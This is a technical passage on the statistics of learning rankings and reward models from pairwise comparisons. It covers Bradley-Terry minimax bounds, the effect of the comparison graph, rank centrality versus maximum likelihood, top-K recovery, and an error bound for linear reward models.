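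The list, called a packing, is built from a result in coding theory that there are exponentially many strings of $N$ zeros and ones, any two of which differ in at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of their positions. For $N=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the construction gives about 15,000 strings, any two of which differ in at least ten positions. Shah and colleagues turn each string into a reward vector by using its entries as coefficients on the eigenvectors of $L$, with larger steps along eigenvectors about which the comparisons give little information. The squared Laplacian distance between any two of these vectors is then between $\alpha\delta^2$ and $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is a scale to be chosen later.

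Next comes the divergence. If two vectors give a pair the reward differences $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$, the divergence between the two distributions of a single label is at most $\zeta(\Delta-\Delta')^2$, where $\zeta$ depends only on $B$. Adding up over the $n$ labels gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\theta'})\le \zeta\, n\,(\theta-\theta')^\top L\,(\theta-\theta').$$

Setting $\delta^2=0.01\,N/(\zeta n)$ makes the divergence at most $0.01N$, while $\log M$ also grows in proportion to $N$. In the example with 100 items, $\beta$ is at most 1 and $\log M$ is about 9.6, so identification fails at least 82% of the time. The worst-case error is therefore at least of order $\delta^2$, or $N/n$. The vectors must also satisfy the bound $B$, so the theorem requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/(\zeta B^2)$.

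The proof of the $N^2/n$ bound for Euclidean error uses a similar packing, but a simple count explains the rate. Each comparison involves two items, so the average item takes part in $2n/N$ comparisons, and no method can estimate its reward with a variance much below $N/n$. Summing over $N$ items gives $N^2/n$.

The proof adds the divergences of single labels, which requires the labels to be independent given the pairs. In general, the divergence of the dataset is a sum of conditional divergences, each for one label given the earlier ones. For the contractor who enters every label ten times, nine tenths of these terms are zero. The bound $N/n$ is still valid, but the true minimax error is ten times larger.

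Dependence can also make the bound false. Suppose 1,000 annotators coordinated their votes on one pair so that the number of wins was always $1{,}000\,p$, rounded up or down. Each vote could still have probability $p$ of being a win, but the count would give $p$ to within 0.001. With 1,000 independent votes, the standard error can be as large as 0.016. Real annotators are unlikely to coordinate like this. The proof also holds under a weaker assumption than independence, that each label follows the Bradley-Terry probability for its pair regardless of earlier labels. If $L$ is replaced by its expected value, the same sum also covers pairs chosen based on earlier answers.

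### The effect of the comparison graph

Shah and colleagues work out their Euclidean bounds for several graphs, spreading the comparisons evenly over the pairs in each graph. For $N=100$, with constants omitted, the squared error is $10^4/n$ for the complete graph, in which annotators compare every pair. It is the same for a star, in which they compare one central item with each of the others, and for an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. For a path, which links each item only to its neighbors in a line, the lower bound is $10^6/n$ and the upper bound is $10^8/n$.

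These orders of magnitude are only a rough guide to how many comparisons to collect, so the table also gives the exact value of $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ and the number of comparisons needed for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per item when all items are equally good. The second number uses the approximate covariance $4L^\dagger/n$.

| Comparison graph on 100 items | Bounds on $n\times$ squared error | $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ | Comparisons for an error of 0.1 |
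|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $10^4$ | 4,900 | 20,000 |
| Star | $10^4$ | 9,700 | 39,000 |
| 10 × 10 grid | $10^4$ to $10^6$ | 12,100 | 48,000 |
| Barbell: two complete groups of 50, one link | $10^6$ to $10^8$ | 68,500 | 274,000 |
| Path | $10^6$ to $10^8$ | 165,000 | 660,000 |

The path needs 33 times as many comparisons as the complete graph, far fewer than the upper bound of $10^8/n$ would suggest. The star needs twice as many as the complete graph, but only if its central item is typical. If the central item scores 4 higher than all the others, each label carries a fourteenth as much information, and the star needs about 550,000 comparisons.

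The barbell needs so many comparisons mainly because its single link receives only one in 2,451. If the designer gives the link one comparison in eighteen and spreads the rest evenly, about 32,000 comparisons are enough. So if a company's annotators have compared responses from two groups of chatbots almost entirely within each group, extra labels on the few pairs that connect the groups would help most.

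Comparing every pair of 100 items even once takes 4,950 labels, while a sparse expander graph in which each item has three opponents has only 150 pairs. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a low-degree expander when labels are scarce.

### The conjecture about the exact rate

For the path and the barbell, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $N$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the true rate for every graph is $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)/n$, up to constants that depend on $B$. They prove this for an easier problem, in which annotators report the reward difference itself with Gaussian noise. Ordinary least squares attains the rate in that problem. For a path, $\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)$ is about $N^3/6$, so if the conjecture is right, the lower bound has the correct order and the upper bound is too large by a factor of $N$.

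When the graph stays fixed and $n$ grows without limit, the inverse Fisher information gives this rate for the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the bound $B$ keeps the weight of every comparison away from zero. The classical theory does not establish how many comparisons are needed before the rate holds.

Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already used effective resistance. They assume $k$ comparisons of each pair in the graph and place one resistor on each pair instead of one on each comparison. If $R_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average resistance between two items, then

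$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(L^\dagger)}{n}=\frac{(N-1)\,R_{\mathrm{avg}}}{2k},$$

so the conjecture amounts to a squared error per item of order $R_{\mathrm{avg}}/k$. On the path of 100 items, the average resistance is about 34 ohms, and on the complete graph it is 0.02.

Their estimator fits the rewards by least squares to the log-odds of the observed win rate on each pair, instead of using maximum likelihood. They measure error on the exponentials $w_i=e^{\theta_i}$, as the sine of the angle between the estimated and true vectors, which is the relative error after the best rescaling. Let $b$ be the largest ratio between two of these weights, and $R_{\max}$ the largest resistance between two items. For large $k$, the squared error is at most of order $\min(b^2R_{\max},\,b^4R_{\mathrm{avg}})/k$ at a fixed confidence level. No estimator can guarantee a squared error below order $R_{\mathrm{avg}}/k$.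 The upper bound shows that, up to logarithmic factors, a two-dimensional grid is as good as a complete graph with the same number of comparisons, a case that Shah and colleagues had left open.

The following year the same three researchers removed the gap in $b$. In Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, the least-squares fit gives less weight to pairs whose log-odds are noisier. For large $k$, its expected squared error is

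$$\frac1k\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr}(L_\gamma^\dagger)}{\|w\|^2},\qquad \gamma_{ij}=\frac{1}{(w_i+w_j)^2},$$

up to a constant that depends on nothing else. Here $L_\gamma$ is the Laplacian with weight $\gamma_{ij}$ on each pair in the graph. The matching lower bound applies near each particular $w$, so it holds even for an estimator that knows the true weights to within a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt k$. With equal weights, the expression reduces to $R_{\mathrm{avg}}/k$ up to a constant. Converting from the sine to Euclidean error on the rewards costs powers of $b$. For bounded rewards and enough comparisons per pair, the graph therefore affects the error in the way Shah and colleagues conjectured.

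The required number of comparisons can be very large. The 2019 theorem requires $k$ to exceed a multiple of $E\log^2(N/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $E$ is the largest number of links that lie on routes between two items. In a complete graph of 100 items, $E$ is 4,950. At $\delta=0.05$, ignoring constants, the theorem requires about 286,000 comparisons of each pair, or 1.4 billion in total, whereas 20,000 in total should give an error of 0.1 under the classical approximation. The 2020 theorem only requires $k$ to be large enough for the given graph and weights. The recent bound by Han, Luo and Xu in terms of effective resistance applies to the maximum-likelihood estimate under a much milder condition, but it has an extra factor of $\log N$.

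All of these theorems assume independent labels. In the least-squares analysis, independence within each pair makes the observed win rate accurate, and independence between pairs lets the errors partly cancel along the routes connecting two items. If the comparisons form a path and one annotator labels every pair, always leaning towards the item on the left, the errors all have the same sign. The error between the two ends then grows in proportion to their distance instead of its square root.

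### More than two options per question

An annotator can also pick the best of several items. Shah and colleagues extend their theorems to choices among $m$ items under a class of models that includes Plackett-Luce. For fixed $m$, only the constants change, so the data-weighted rate is still $N/n$ and the best possible Euclidean rate is still $N^2/n$. They also report that Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) independently bounded the minimax error for Plackett-Luce data up to logarithmic factors.

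When the items are equally good, choosing the best of $m$ gives $2(m-1)/m$ times as much information as one pairwise comparison. This factor is 1.5 for four options and stays below 2 however many options there are. Since reading four long responses takes about twice as long as reading two, asking for the best of four can yield less information per hour than asking about pairs.

The error from numeric ratings scales in the same way. If annotators rate each item $n/N$ times with noise variance $\tau^2$, the total squared error is $\tau^2N^2/n$. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore depends on how noisy the individual answers are, not on the number of items or answers.

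### What the Bradley-Terry form buys

When the comparisons form a path, each item is compared only with its neighbors. The Bradley-Terry model can still predict how the first item would fare against the last, because it assumes that reward differences add up along the path. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) study what can be estimated without that assumption in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*.

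Some analyses assume only *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that the items have a true ranking and that an item is at least as likely to beat a lower-ranked opponent as a higher-ranked one. Bradley-Terry satisfies this condition, but so does the "noisy sorting" model, in which the better item wins with the same probability, say 0.75, however far apart the two items are in the ranking.

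Under Bradley-Terry, unlimited labels on any connected graph reveal every preference probability. Under strong stochastic transitivity they may not. Take a star whose central item happens to be the best of 100. In the noisy-sorting model, each of the other 99 loses to it equally often, so the labels contain no information about how those 99 rank among themselves. Pananjady and colleagues show that if a graph contains $\alpha$ items of which annotators have compared no two, the worst-case mean squared error over all preference probabilities is at least

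$$\frac{\alpha(\alpha-1)}{4N^2}.$$

For the star this is 0.243. Predicting 50% for every pair without any data gives an error of at most 0.25, so in the worst case even unlimited labels on a star barely reduce the error.

A second version of the bound covers two groups of items with no comparisons between them. For the barbell, it shows that the error is at least 0.061. The labels give the ranking within each group, but the single link gives little information about how the two rankings interleave. Under Bradley-Terry, that link would determine the position of one whole group relative to the other.

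This bound does not depend on whether the labels are independent. It holds even when the probability for every compared pair is known exactly, so collecting more or better labels for those pairs cannot lower it. The researcher can lower it by assigning items to positions in the graph at random, which makes consistent estimation possible again for many common graphs. The error then depends on the graph only through each item's number of opponents. Pananjady and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that when annotators compare all pairs, or pairs chosen at random, assuming strong stochastic transitivity instead of a parametric model increases the error by only logarithmic factors.

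Some developers train a *preference model* that takes two responses and returns a probability without assigning a reward to either. Such a model can represent cycles. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) estimate the statistical disadvantage of this flexibility in a simple example. For one prompt with $K$ responses, annotators label every pair $m$ times, and the true probabilities follow a reward model that is linear instead of logistic, $p_{ij}=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$. One estimator uses the observed win rate on each pair, and the other computes a reward for each response from its average win rate against all the others.

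With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all pairs is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2m}}\quad\text{(separate pairs)},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{mK^2}}\quad\text{(rewards)}.$$

The first bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt K$. For 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and $\delta=0.05$, the bounds are 0.25 and 0.04. These are upper bounds, but the actual errors in this example also differ by a similar factor if all responses are equally good. Each observed win rate then has a standard error of 0.05, and the largest of the 4,950 errors is typically about 0.19. The largest error from the reward estimates is about 0.025.

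The example is an extreme case, because a neural preference model shares features across pairs instead of learning each pair separately. The example also assumes that a reward function exists, which excludes cyclic preferences. When preferences are cyclic, only the separate win rates converge to the right probabilities.

The advantage of the reward estimator also depends on labels being independent across pairs. Formenti and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent terms, to all the labels that involve a given response. Suppose instead that the same 100 annotators each label all 4,950 pairs, and that an annotator who likes a response tends to favor it in all 99 of its comparisons. That annotator's 99 labels give little more information about the response than one label would. In the extreme case, the standard error of each estimated reward rises from 0.005 to 0.05.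 The bound for separate pairs does not change, because each pair still has 100 labels from different people.

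## Rank centrality compared with maximum likelihood

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) introduced rank centrality, a close rival to maximum likelihood. It replaces the likelihood with a random walk over the items and needs only one eigenvector computation. In their experiments it ran about ten times faster than their maximum-likelihood program, although they had not tuned that program's step size.

### A walk towards the winners

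Imagine a walker standing on item $i$. At each step the walker picks an opponent $j$ of $i$ and moves there with a probability equal to the share of their comparisons that $j$ won. Write $\hat p_{ji}$ for that share and $D_{\max}$ for the largest number of opponents any item has. The probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{\hat p_{ji}}{D_{\max}},$$

and with the remaining probability the walker stays put. The score $\hat\pi_i$ is the share of time that the walker spends on item $i$ in the long run. An item therefore scores highly if it beats many others, or if it beats a few that themselves score highly.

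To see why this recovers the true scores, replace the observed win rates by the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, with $w_i=e^{\theta_i}$. Then

$$w_i P_{ij}=\frac{1}{D_{\max}}\cdot\frac{w_iw_j}{w_i+w_j}=w_jP_{ji}.$$

This is the *detailed balance* condition. If the walker's chance of being on each item is proportional to $w$, it moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$, so the chances never change. Summing over $i$ confirms this: $\sum_i w_iP_{ij}=w_j\sum_i P_{ji}=w_j$. On a connected comparison graph, no other distribution stays unchanged, so the walker's long-run share of time on item $i$ is $w_i/\sum_j w_j$.

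In an example with three items of weights 6, 2 and 1, each item has two opponents, so the walker moves from item 1 to item 2 with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac28=\tfrac18$ and back with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac68=\tfrac38$. Moves between these two items balance when the walker is on item 1 three times as often as on item 2, since $6\times\tfrac18=2\times\tfrac38$. The other two pairs balance in the same way, so in the long run the walker spends 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 of its time on the three items.

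With real labels, the balance is only approximate. Suppose annotators compare each pair 20 times. Item 1 beats item 2 in 15 comparisons and item 3 in 17, and item 2 beats item 3 in 12. Scaled to add up to 9, the rank-centrality scores are 5.97, 1.89 and 1.14, and the maximum-likelihood scores are 5.98, 1.85 and 1.17.

If item 1 had won all 40 of its comparisons, the walker would never leave it, and the scores would be 1, 0 and 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite in this case. In general, the walker can get from every item to every other exactly when Ford's condition holds, so rank centrality gives every item a positive score exactly when a finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists. To avoid zeros, Negahban and colleagues suggest adding a small number $\varepsilon$ to both items' win counts in each pair before computing the win rates.

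The difference between the methods becomes clear when one writes down the equation that each solves for item $i$. In the long run the walker arrives at $i$ as often as it leaves. Rearranging this condition gives

$$\sum_j(\hat\pi_i+\hat\pi_j)\Big(\hat p_{ij}-\frac{\hat\pi_i}{\hat\pi_i+\hat\pi_j}\Big)=0,\qquad\text{against}\qquad \sum_j\Big(\hat p_{ij}-\frac{\hat w_i}{\hat w_i+\hat w_j}\Big)=0$$

for maximum likelihood, where the sums run over the opponents of $i$. Both equations balance observed win rates against fitted ones. Rank centrality gives more weight to results against strong opponents, and maximum likelihood treats all comparisons alike. If the comparison graph has no cycles, as with a path or a star, both methods fit every observed win rate exactly and so agree.

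### Two error bounds and two uses of independence

The first theorem of Negahban and colleagues covers any fixed connected graph with $k$ independent comparisons of each pair in it. As before, $b$ is the largest ratio between two weights, and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest number of opponents. The graph enters through its spectral gap $\xi$, which measures how quickly a walker who chooses opponents uniformly at random forgets the starting point. It is close to 1 for a complete graph and close to 0 for a graph with a bottleneck. For any constant $C\ge 8$, with probability at least $1-4N^{-C/8}$,

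$$\frac{\|\hat\pi-\pi\|}{\|\pi\|}\le C\,b^{5/2}\,\frac{D_{\max}}{D_{\min}}\cdot\frac1\xi\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{k\,D_{\max}}},$$

provided $k$ is large enough to make the right-hand side at most one half.

The proof treats the observed walk as the exact walk plus a noise matrix $E=\hat P-P$. At each step the exact walk shrinks the existing error, and the noise adds more. The two effects balance when the error is roughly the size of $E$ divided by the spectral gap of the exact walk. That gap is at least $\xi D_{\min}/(b^2D_{\max})$, and changing norms multiplies the bound by another $\sqrt b$, which gives the factor $b^{5/2}$.

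The proof that $E$ is small requires independent labels. Each entry of $E$ is the error in one win rate divided by $D_{\max}$, and concentration inequalities for sums of independent matrices bound the size of $E$ by $C\sqrt{\log N/(kD_{\max})}$. The factor $D_{\max}$ appears under the root because errors from different opponents cancel. They do not cancel in the earlier example, where each annotator labels every pair and favors the items they like in every comparison. With $k$ such annotators, independent of one another, one can apply the matrix inequality to annotators instead of labels, but the bound on $E$ becomes of order $\sqrt{\log N/k}$, which is almost eight times as large when each item has 60 opponents.

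The bound exaggerates the effect of a poor comparison graph. For the barbell of 100 items, $\xi$ is about 0.0008, so the theorem requires more than a million times as many comparisons as on the complete graph, whereas the classical approximation gave a factor of 14. The theorem gives no guarantee for a path, a star or a grid, although rank centrality still works on these graphs. A random walk that moves at every step on them alternates between two sets of items, so $\xi$ is zero.

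In the second theorem, a random draw includes each pair in the graph with probability $p$, independently of all other pairs. An item then has about $Np$ opponents and $Npk$ comparisons. If $Np\ge 10C^2\log N$ and $Npk\ge 128\,C^2b^5\log N$, then with probability at least $1-10N^{-C/8}$,

$$\frac{\|\hat\pi-\pi\|}{\|\pi\|}\le 8C\,b^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{Npk}}.$$

This theorem needs independent selection of pairs as well as independent labels. Independent selection ensures that every item has between half and one and a half times the average number of opponents, and that $\xi$ is at least one half. If a developer chose pairs another way, such as mostly within topics, neither bound is guaranteed. The developer can still compute $\xi$ and the degree ratio for the actual graph and apply the first theorem, as long as earlier labels did not influence the choice of pairs.

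For fixed $b$, the second bound matches the minimax rate up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log N}$. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, later removed that factor.

### Simulations far below the theorem's threshold

Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items with evenly spaced log-scores and $b=10$. They compared each item 32 times with each of about 60 others, or roughly 1,900 comparisons per item. They then varied each quantity in turn. Averaged over 20 runs, the errors of rank centrality and maximum likelihood were almost indistinguishable from each other and from the Cramér–Rao bound, the limit that the Fisher information sets for unbiased estimators.

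This experiment falls far short of the theorem's conditions. With $C=1$, the theorem requires about $7.7\times10^7$ comparisons per item, some 40,000 times as many as the simulation used. (The proof has 288 where the theorem has 128, which would more than double this requirement.) Even then the guarantee would be useless, because the allowed failure probability, $10\times400^{-1/8}$, exceeds 1. A meaningful guarantee for 400 items needs $C$ above 3, which requires more than 560 opponents per item, but only 399 are available.

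The error bound is equally loose. At 1,900 comparisons per item and $C=1$, it allows a relative error of about 140, or 14,000%, while the inverse Fisher information predicts about 5%. The same paper's bound for maximum likelihood is tighter but still uninformative here, because it allows a typical error of 5.7 in each log-score when the whole range is 2.3. These theorems establish how the error scales with $N$ and the number of comparisons, but their bounds are too loose for planning a budget.

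Another simulation compared rank centrality with simpler methods. The Borda count ranks items by their overall share of wins, which depends on the opponents each item faced, so its error stopped shrinking even with more comparisons per pair. In 2012 international cricket, for example, England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but rank centrality without regularization put England third and Scotland twelfth of 16 teams because it accounted for the strength of their opponents. In the simulation, the error of several older random-walk methods also stopped shrinking, even though their walks differ only slightly from rank centrality's.

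### A newspaper poll and a racing season

The true scores are unknown in real data, so Negahban and colleagues measured stability on an online *Washington Post* poll about who had the worst year in Washington. Users compared pairs drawn from 67 political figures and institutions. Negahban and colleagues ranked the full data with each method, deleted some of the pairs at random, ranked again and recorded how far the average entry moved. Rankings from rank centrality, maximum likelihood and one of the older random-walk methods moved less than those from the Borda count and the other walks. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that always returned alphabetical order would be perfectly stable. Each user answered a series of questions, and deleting pairs does not show whether a user's answers depended on one another.

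Without regularization, rank centrality can rank competitors too highly on the basis of a single event. In data from the 2002 NASCAR season, it put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had driven in only one race and finished fourth. The researchers had split 36 races, each with 43 drivers, into pairwise results, after removing four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. With regularization at $\varepsilon=3$, Jones and Pruett dropped to eleventh and twelfth. Maximum likelihood with a small ridge penalty ranked them 23rd and 24th.

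Both the likelihood and the random walk treat one fourth place as 39 wins in 42 separate matches, which is part of the trouble, because all 42 results come from one race in one car. Regularization pulls such a driver's estimated score towards the middle, but its strength is not tied to how dependent the results are.

### Finding the top $K$

Often the aim is only to find the best $K$ items, such as the ten best of 200 chatbots. Like uniform consistency, this depends on the largest error over all items, whereas the bounds above control only an average. Chen, Fan and colleagues therefore bounded the largest error. For bounded $b$ and randomly selected pairs, with $Np$ at least a large multiple of $\log N$, they showed that with high probability

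$$\frac{\max_i|\hat\pi_i-\pi_i|}{\max_i\pi_i}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{Npk}}.$$

Maximum likelihood with a suitable ridge penalty satisfies the same bound. The largest error for any item is therefore only about $\sqrt{\log N}$ times the typical error, or 2.4 times for 400 items.

Exact recovery of the top $K$ follows. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the weights of items $K$ and $K+1$, as a fraction of the largest weight. If every item's error is less than $\delta/2$ of the largest weight, every top-$K$ item still ranks above all the others. About $N\log N/\delta^2$ total comparisons are therefore enough, up to a constant, and an earlier lower bound shows that no method can succeed with a smaller order of magnitude.

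The constants in this theorem grow like $b^2$ for rank centrality and $b^4$ for maximum likelihood, which might suggest that rank centrality copes better with a wide range of scores. In fact it copes worse. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, worked out the constant exactly. Let $\Delta=\theta_K-\theta_{K+1}$ be the gap in log-scores. For large $N$, maximum likelihood finds the top $K$ without error if the number of comparisons per item exceeds

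$$Npk=\frac{2V}{\Delta^2}\Big(\sqrt{\log K}+\sqrt{\log(N-K)}\Big)^2$$

by any fixed percentage. Here $V/(Npk)$ is the variance of the estimated log-score of an item near the cut-off, for the least favorable arrangement of the other scores. The formula has a simple origin. The unluckiest of the $K$ top items comes out too low by about $\sqrt{2V\log K/(Npk)}$, the luckiest of the others comes out too high by about $\sqrt{2V\log(N-K)/(Npk)}$, and recovery requires the two errors together to be smaller than $\Delta$.

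If the number of comparisons is below the threshold by a fixed percentage, every method fails with probability at least 0.95 for some scores. The proof of this result assumes at least order $(\log N)^8$ comparisons per pair. Rank centrality has a threshold of the same form, but with $V$ replaced by a constant $\overline V$ that is larger unless all the scores are equal.

Suppose we want to select the top quarter of the items. With $b=10$, the formulas give $V\approx8.0$ and $\overline V\approx9.0$. To separate the top 50 of 200 items with a gap of 0.2, maximum likelihood needs about 7,100 comparisons per item and rank centrality about 8,000. With $b=100$, the constants are about 15 and 66, so rank centrality needs more than four times as many comparisons as maximum likelihood.

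This loss occurs because rank centrality gives extra weight to results against strong opponents. Among near equals the weights $\hat\pi_i+\hat\pi_j$ hardly vary and the loss is negligible, but when scores differ widely, a few results against the strongest opponents dominate. In the simulation with 400 items, if one treats the other items' scores as known, rank centrality has a variance about 3% larger than maximum likelihood for the best item and about 27% larger for the worst. The simulation showed no difference between the methods because the researchers measured error on the items' weights $\pi_i$, which depends mostly on the best items.

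Chen, Fan and colleagues also found nearly identical success rates for the two methods in a simulation where the top items all shared one score and the rest shared another. Chen, Gao and Zhang point out that when the gap between the two scores is small, this is close to the case of equal constants. They repeated the experiment with the same outcome, then tried more varied scores, and maximum likelihood did better every time. However, those scores ranged over 10 units, so the odds of the best item beating the worst were about 22,000 to 1. For chatbots of similar quality, the choice of method matters far less than the number of labels.

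Few applications require a perfect list. Chen, Gao and Zhang also bound the proportion of wrongly selected items, which falls exponentially in $Npk\Delta^2/V$. For the top quarter, the proportion tends to zero if this quantity grows with $N$, however slowly, while for the top five their bound requires it to exceed $2\log N$.

### Leaving one item out

The bounds on the largest error rely on a technique called leave-one-out analysis. For rank centrality, the error of item $m$ has three parts. One is the noise in the item's own comparisons, which Hoeffding's inequality controls. Another is a fraction of the item's own error, which moves to the left-hand side of the equation. The difficult part is

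$$\sum_{j\ne m}(\hat\pi_j-\pi_j)\,\hat P_{jm},$$

in which the errors of the other items multiply the results of item $m$ against them. If the two were independent, the fluctuations in the products would largely cancel. They are not, because the results of item $m$ helped to determine the other items' scores.

Chen, Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by computing a second set of scores $\pi^{(m)}$, replacing every comparison involving item $m$ with its expected value. These scores do not depend on the outcomes of item $m$'s comparisons, so the standard inequalities apply to the sum with $\pi^{(m)}_j$ in place of $\hat\pi_j$. The replacement also changes the scores little, since it affects only the comparisons involving one of the $N$ items. Repeating the argument for each item bounds all the errors at once.

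The proof for maximum likelihood with a ridge penalty uses a hypothetical gradient descent that starts at the true rewards, alongside $N$ copies that each leave out one item. The penalty is needed to make the descent converge, so the proof left open whether maximum likelihood is as accurate without it. Chen, Gao and Zhang proved that it is, using a leave-one-out argument without gradient descent.

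The argument requires $\pi^{(m)}$ to be independent of the comparisons of item $m$, including the choice of opponents, which is why the proofs assume that pairs are selected independently. Shared annotators can also violate this independence. Suppose item $m$ is a long response, and the annotators who judged it favor long responses and also judged many other pairs. Item $m$ then beats short opponents too often, and those opponents have scores that are too low even in the fit without $m$. As a result, the products in the sum tend to have the same sign and no longer cancel.

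A possible repair is to leave out every label from any annotator who judged item $m$. If annotators are independent of one another and each contributes at most $s$ labels, this removes at most a fraction $2s/N$ of the data. With 1,000 items and five labels per annotator, that limit is 1%, and the remaining scores should change little. With 500 labels per annotator, the same rule could remove the entire dataset.

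## Linear reward models: the error on comparisons already seen

A preference dataset for a chatbot usually contains each response only once, so $N$ responses give only $N/2$ comparisons, as Sun points out. With 20,000 responses to 10,000 prompts, fitting a separate score for each response means estimating 20,000 parameters from 10,000 labels. The linear reward model $r_\theta(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a)$ with 100 features has only 100 parameters.

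Each comparison now enters the likelihood only through the feature difference

$$z_i=\phi(x_i,a_i)-\phi(x_i,b_i),$$

and the label is 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i)$. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses this form to reduce the analysis of a linear reward model to parameter estimation in logistic regression.

### The bound

Zhu and colleagues assume that the features are known and fixed, that no feature vector is longer than $R$, and that $\theta^*$ is no longer than $B$ and has coordinates that sum to zero. They maximize the likelihood over parameters that satisfy the same two restrictions. The data covariance is

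$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top,$$

and for an estimation error $v=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, the data-weighted error $v^\top\Sigma v=\frac1n\sum_i(v^\top z_i)^2$ is again the average squared error in the reward differences of the compared pairs. Write $\|v\|_A=\sqrt{v^\top Av}$. Their Lemma 3.1 establishes that for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{2RB}+e^{-2RB}},$$

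where $C$ is a universal constant. (The lemma as printed has $RB$ in the exponents, but the proof derives $2RB$. The proof is right, because two feature vectors of length $R$ can differ by $2R$.)

The number of prompts and responses does not appear in the bound. What counts is the number of labels per feature.

The fixed list of items is a special case. Give item $j$ the feature vector $e_j$, with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $d=N$, each feature difference is $e_{a_i}-e_{b_i}$, and $\Sigma$ is the graph Laplacian $L$. The squared bound becomes $N/n$ up to constants, the rate that Shah and colleagues proved for fixed items. Zhu and colleagues say that their lemma generalizes that result, and that a similar lower-bound argument shows the bound's order in $d$ and $n$ is the best possible.

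The term with $\lambda$ is needed only for directions of $\theta$ in which no compared pair differs. If the allowed set contains no such directions, as when the comparison graph is connected and the scores sum to zero, one can set $\lambda=0$. Otherwise, choosing $\lambda$ of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/(B^2\gamma^2n)$ keeps the bound at the same order as with $\lambda=0$.

### The proof

The proof compares the average logistic loss, $F(\theta)=-\ell(r_\theta)/n$, at the estimate with its value at the truth. Let $\varepsilon_i=y_i-\sigma(\theta^{*\top}z_i)$ be the noise in label $i$, the gap between the label and its probability. The first two derivatives of $F$ are

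$$\nabla F(\theta^*)=-g,\quad g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_iz_i,\qquad\qquad \nabla^2F(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,$$

so $g$ is the score divided by $n$.

**Optimality.** The true parameter lies in the set over which the estimate minimizes the loss, so $F(\hat\theta)\le F(\theta^*)$.

**Curvature.** For every allowed $\theta$, the predicted difference $\theta^\top z_i$ lies between $-2RB$ and $2RB$. The slope $\sigma'(t)=1/(2+e^t+e^{-t})$ is smallest at the ends of this range, where it equals $\gamma$. Hence $\nabla^2F(\theta)\succeq\gamma\Sigma$ everywhere between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$, and Taylor's theorem gives

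$$F(\hat\theta)\ge F(\theta^*)-g^\top v+\frac\gamma2\,v^\top\Sigma v.$$

Combining this with optimality leaves $\frac\gamma2v^\top\Sigma v\le g^\top v$. If the error is large, then it must line up with the noise.

**Cauchy–Schwarz.** Let $G=\|g\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}$ and $u=\|v\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$. Then $g^\top v\le Gu$. Both parameters have length at most $B$, so $\|v\|\le2B$, and adding $\frac\gamma2\lambda\|v\|^2\le2\gamma\lambda B^2$ to both sides gives

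$$\frac\gamma2u^2\le Gu+2\gamma\lambda B^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad u\le\frac{2G}{\gamma}+2B\sqrt\lambda .$$

**Concentration.** It remains to show that $G$ is small. Stack the feature differences into a matrix $Z$ with $n$ rows and the noise terms into a vector $\varepsilon$. Then

$$G^2=\varepsilon^\top M\varepsilon,\qquad M=\frac1{n^2}Z(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}Z^\top .$$

The matrix $M$ has at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, none of them above $1/n$. Given the pairs, the noise terms are independent with mean zero, and each has variance at most $1/4$. In the double sum $\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ the terms with $i\ne j$ therefore average to zero, and the expected value of $G^2$ is at most $d/(4n)$. Zhu and colleagues then apply an inequality that Hsu and colleagues proved in 2012 for quadratic forms of this kind. Since each $\varepsilon_i$ ranges over an interval of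 length 1, it yields, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$G^2\le\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)}+2\log(1/\delta)}{4n}\le\frac{2d+3\log(1/\delta)}{4n}.$$

Substituting this into the bound on $u$ proves the lemma with explicit constants:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le\frac1\gamma\sqrt{\frac{2d+3\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+2B\sqrt\lambda .$$

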